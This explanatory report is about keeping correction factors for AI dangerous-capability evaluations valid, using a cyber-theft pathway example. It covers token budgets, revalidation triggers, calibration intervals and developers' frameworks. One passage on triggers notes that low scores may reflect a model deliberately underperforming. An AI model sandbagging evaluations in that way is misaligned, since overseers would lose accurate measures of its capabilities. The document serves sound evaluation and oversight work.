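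Larger token budgets also help newer models more than older ones. AISI measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. It found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. A correction for the difference in budget between component tests and full runs will therefore go out of date as new models appear.

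McFadyen and colleagues separated the gains of newer models into three parts. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on five of the six they succeeded more consistently at the tasks they could solve. On four of the six, including the cyber tasks, they also used fewer tokens per solved task. The lower token use may help explain why a new model would lose less at the hand-offs. A model that uses fewer tokens on the easy steps has more left to retry the hard ones, even if it plans no better than its predecessor.

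The number of tokens a real attacker can afford also changes. AISI points out that as the cost per token falls, capabilities that were too expensive to use become accessible. A correction estimated from runs at 100 million tokens may fit what an attacker can afford this year but understate what the same model could do for the same money next year.

If evaluators record how many tokens each successful run used, they can calculate the success rate at any smaller budget without new runs. A run that finished after 30 million tokens counts as a success at budgets of 30 million or more and as a failure at smaller ones. Evaluators can then calculate an integration factor for each budget and see whether it was still rising at the limit. If it was, the factor is only a lower bound, and a larger budget requires new runs. This method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller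 budget, which may not be true if the agent can see how many tokens it has left.

### Events that should trigger a new validation

An evaluator can decide in advance which changes invalidate a correction. The table lists six suggested triggers and a possible rule for the theft. The numbers are illustrative, since no one has published data that would show the best values.

| Trigger | Why the correction may fail | Possible rule for the theft |
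|---|---|---|
| Large move on the components | A model that is much better at the steps may also be better at joining them | The prediction moves by more than 0.10 |
| Saturated battery | The prediction can't rise any further, even if the model improves | The model passes every attempt at three of the five steps |
| New tools or scaffolding | The agent may keep better notes or recover from more errors | Any change in how the agent stores notes or summarises its work |
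| Larger token budget | The agent has more retries and can finish longer runs | The affordable budget doubles |
| New training method | The model may handle long tasks differently without scoring higher on short ones | The developer trains on long, multi-step tasks for the first time |
| Prediction close to a capability threshold | A small error in the correction would change the decision | The plausible range for the corrected estimate includes 0.25 |

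Several of these triggers resemble current practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers may decide in advance how large an increase in performance, or how much elapsed time, will lead to a more comprehensive assessment. The Forum also says that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, may need separate assessment even if the model's benchmark scores are lower than before. Unexpectedly low scores can also call for more testing, because they may come from a faulty test or a model deliberately underperforming. For the theft, a large fall in the prediction should therefore trigger a repeat validation run, just as a large rise does.

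The last trigger in the table depends on how uncertain the correction is. The ten runs on the old model were compatible with an integration factor between 0.01 and 1.24. For the new model, with its component-based prediction of 0.62, the corrected estimate could be anything from under 0.01 to 0.77. That range includes the threshold of 0.25, so the evaluator needs new runs. For a smaller model with a prediction of 0.15, even the highest factor gives only 0.19, which is below the threshold. Full runs on that model would be unlikely to change the decision, so the evaluator can skip them unless another trigger applies.

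Near a threshold, a developer may have very little time for validation. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations over the previous few days. A month-long validation exercise would have come too late to inform this announcement, although it could still have informed later release decisions.

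Developers also want to know whether they have to validate every checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessing one checkpoint thoroughly, then using automated measurements to verify that later changes stay within acceptable limits. It says these techniques are not yet reliable, so developers make conservative assumptions about how much a later checkpoint might have improved. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview are a good reason for this caution.

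Evaluators should write down the triggers for a repeat run before they know the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, warned in its 2024 example protocol that developers may face intense pressure to get a particular result when they update an evaluation after a model crosses a threshold. It wanted independent experts, and the public where possible, to examine the new tests. A developer would face the same pressure when deciding whether a change in scaffolding is large enough that it must stop using a favourable correction.

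### Fixed calendars and adjustable intervals

A fixed calendar is easier to audit than a list of triggers. An outside reviewer can check whether the developer did new validation runs within six months, whereas deciding whether a training method is "new" takes judgement and inside knowledge. Scheduled runs also detect gradual changes that never set off any single trigger.

The right interval between checks depends on how fast models improve, which evaluators have had trouble estimating. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At the November rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.7 between checks six months apart. At the February rate it would grow by a factor of 2.4, and evaluators would have to check every three and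 a half months to keep the growth between checks at 1.7.

Short intervals between assessments can also get in the way of better testing. Until October 2024, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of data. Anthropic found that this forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. It changed the period to six months and kept a separate rule that called for an assessment when effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold.

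Laboratories that calibrate measuring instruments often adjust the time between checks to the instrument's record. They can wait longer to recheck a set of scales that is still accurate, and they recheck it sooner if it has drifted too far. An evaluator could schedule checks of a correction in the same way, starting with a six-month interval, extending it to nine months after a successful check and cutting it to three after a failed one.

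Ten full runs are a less precise check than the one used for scales. In the example of the new model, the old correction gives 0.17 and the true rate is 0.34. Ten runs would fail to detect this error 77 per cent of the time, and the evaluator would then extend the interval between checks for a correction that gives half the true rate. An evaluator should therefore extend the interval only after a check with enough runs to detect an error of the size that matters, or after several small checks that together would have detected it.

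Scales also drift gradually, while a developer can replace a model overnight. Checking at intervals therefore suits conditions that change gradually while a model remains in use, such as the price of tokens and the quality of publicly available scaffolding. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that ways of getting more out of a model often improve quickly after its release, so developers may treat a component test result as valid for a limited time and schedule the next assessment according to how fast those techniques are advancing. A new model or training method should trigger a check at once, however recent the last one was. A reasonable scheme would use triggers for sudden changes and a maximum interval, shortened after each failed check, for everything else.

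A failed check also affects past decisions. A laboratory that finds its scales were wrong normally reviews the measurements it has made since the last successful check. Similarly, if a correction factor fails a check, the developer would recalculate the estimate for any model that the old factor led it to release without safeguards, and decide whether to add them.

### What the frameworks require

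Anthropic's current policy sets a schedule for reports but leaves the choice of tests open. The company commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with every new model. Each report covers its models' capabilities, the threats they might pose and the protections in place. Between reports, it will analyse the risks of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It will also analyse the risks of a model it uses internally within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage by the AI system or from automated research.

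Each Risk Report has to include evidence about capabilities, but Anthropic does not commit to any full-pathway run or to checking component tests against one. It says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. One of its thresholds does cover a whole pathway. A model passes it if a well-resourced team could use the model to accomplish the "end-to-end" design and deployment of a new chemical or biological weapon, which would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists. A developer that relied on component tests to judge this threshold would have to assume something about how well the separate steps can be combined.

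OpenAI distinguishes more explicitly between tests that need few resources and tests that need many. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI can now improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep pace. OpenAI calls these scalable evaluations and supplements them with expert-led "deep dives". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarises the plan as combining evaluations that need few resources with less frequent, more rigorous ones. Of the developers' rules, this is the closest to the calibration proposal, because OpenAI describes the deep dives as validating the scalable evaluations.

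OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, describes this validation in more detail. Before deployment, OpenAI runs scalable evaluations as proxies for whether a model has reached a new risk tier, using performance thresholds set in advance. It then considers additional evidence to validate the findings, such as red-teaming by human experts, consultations with specialists and resource-intensive third-party evaluations. These third-party evaluations could include a cyber range or a laboratory trial, but OpenAI doesn't require either. It also doesn't commit to calculating a predicted success rate, comparing it with an observed one, or using the difference to correct later results. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

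The same document has rules on when to look again. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident. It will also decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in three cases:

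- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code.

OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", such as the release of an updated model, to find out whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. These trigger points resemble the triggers in the table above, but a lighter evaluation would normally consist of component tests. The first exemption is also less reliable if the developer judges change by component scores, because a saturated battery of component tests would show no material change between two checkpoints even if the newer one completed a pathway twice as often.

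OpenAI makes these decisions every six months to apply the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which model developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The duties OpenAI lists under the Code concern risk assessments, reports and their updates. They do not include making full-pathway runs or comparing component tests with such runs.

The Frontier Model Forum groups Google's Frontier Safety Framework with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, in which the developer specifies dangerous capabilities in advance and assesses its models against them. The Forum says developers may run studies outside their framework's schedule to validate and calibrate other assessments, but it gives no common interval for these studies.

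Existing rules could accommodate a correction that expires. OpenAI already documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. A developer that used an integration factor could use the same document to list the conditions under which the factor expires. For the theft, the entry might read, "valid for this checkpoint at up to 100 million tokens, until the component-based prediction exceeds 0.46 or the agent software changes".

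### The cost of checking and the cost of a stale correction

Validating every model in full would be expensive. In its example protocol, METR suggested that one complete evaluation of a model's ability to act autonomously should take less than a month and cost less than $2 million. Ten of these a year would cost up to $20 million, and METR thought the smallest frontier developers might struggle to afford much more than that. It also noted that a developer that evaluates its models at every doubling of effective compute without interrupting training might need to run several overlapping evaluations.

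METR proposed, as a direction for future work, an approach similar to calibration. If someone could find cheaper approximations whose results had a roughly known relationship to those of the full evaluations, developers could use the approximations widely and reserve the full evaluations for the highest-stakes situations. That relationship would need new checks as models changed, so developers would still have to run full evaluations, though perhaps less often.

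Evaluators can use small checks to decide when to run a larger one. Suppose they make three full runs with every new checkpoint and treat two or more successes as an alarm. If the corrected estimate of 0.17 is still right, the alarm goes off about 8 per cent of the time. It goes off 68 per cent of the time if the true rate has risen to 0.62, but only 27 per cent of the time if it has risen to 0.34. Three runs will therefore catch most very large changes but miss most moderate ones. They are most useful when the corrected estimate is close to zero, because even one success is then unlikely if the estimate is right. If the estimated rate is one success in a hundred runs, for example, the chance of a success in three runs is only 3 per cent.

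If the evaluator knows why the last prediction failed, it can retest that part alone. In the theft example, the runs stopped at step four because step three produced a bad map. Instead of making 20 full runs, the evaluator could have the new model do those two steps in sequence 20 times. This would show whether the old problem remains, but it would miss any new problem in other steps. AISI is also developing ways to forecast a model's performance at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets, and trying to define the smallest budget at which a result is informative. Either would reduce the cost of validation on cyber ranges.

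The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that, because threat simulations take so many resources, developers might run them periodically to assess the risk from AI systems in general, then apply the results to representative models. This makes sense for learning which steps are hard for a human attacker, since that may change slowly. It is riskier for an integration factor, because a factor measured on one model would be applied to another, and the two may differ most in how well they join steps together.

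Trials with people are the hardest to keep up to date. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and by the time they published the results in 2026, developers had released newer AI models. A developer could not wait for such a trial before each release. It could still use the results to improve its model of the pathway, for example by adding the steps at which most novices failed. It could then use component tests to estimate how much the new AI model helps with each step.

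How much a stale correction factor matters depends on its direction and on what the developer does when it expires. Suppose the developer keeps using the old factor until someone proves it wrong. The new model's estimate stays at 0.17, below the threshold, so the developer releases the model without extra safeguards. If the true rate is 0.34, nobody will notice the error until someone does more runs, and the developer has no reason to hurry because new runs can only make its position worse.

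If a downward correction lapses when it expires, the estimate goes back to the uncorrected 0.62, and the developer has to apply the safeguards unless new runs justify a lower figure. A developer that thinks the safeguards are unnecessary then has a reason to pay for validation. It can skip the runs if the safeguards are cheap, but a few dozen full runs are probably a good investment if the safeguards would delay a valuable release by months. METR recommends a similar default for its own protocol. If the confidence interval for a model's score includes the threshold, the evaluator either makes more runs, with an allowance for stopping early, or treats the model as above the threshold.

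The default should be the opposite for upward corrections. If full runs showed that an earlier model did better than its component-based prediction, the evaluator should keep that correction for the new model until new runs contradict it, because dropping it would lower the estimate without evidence.

Letting downward corrections lapse gives developers a reason to make validation runs, but also a reason to make them badly. A run with poor scaffolding or too few tokens is cheap and will probably fail, which would restore the favourable correction. METR thinks testers will always need some way to verify that a developer made a reasonable effort to draw out a model's abilities, because most models do poorly on long autonomous tasks without that effort. It suggests that outside evaluators could do the elicitation themselves or check the developer's report. For a validation run, they would also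 need the component results and the token budgets for both kinds of test, to see whether the developer had put as much effort into the full runs as into the components.
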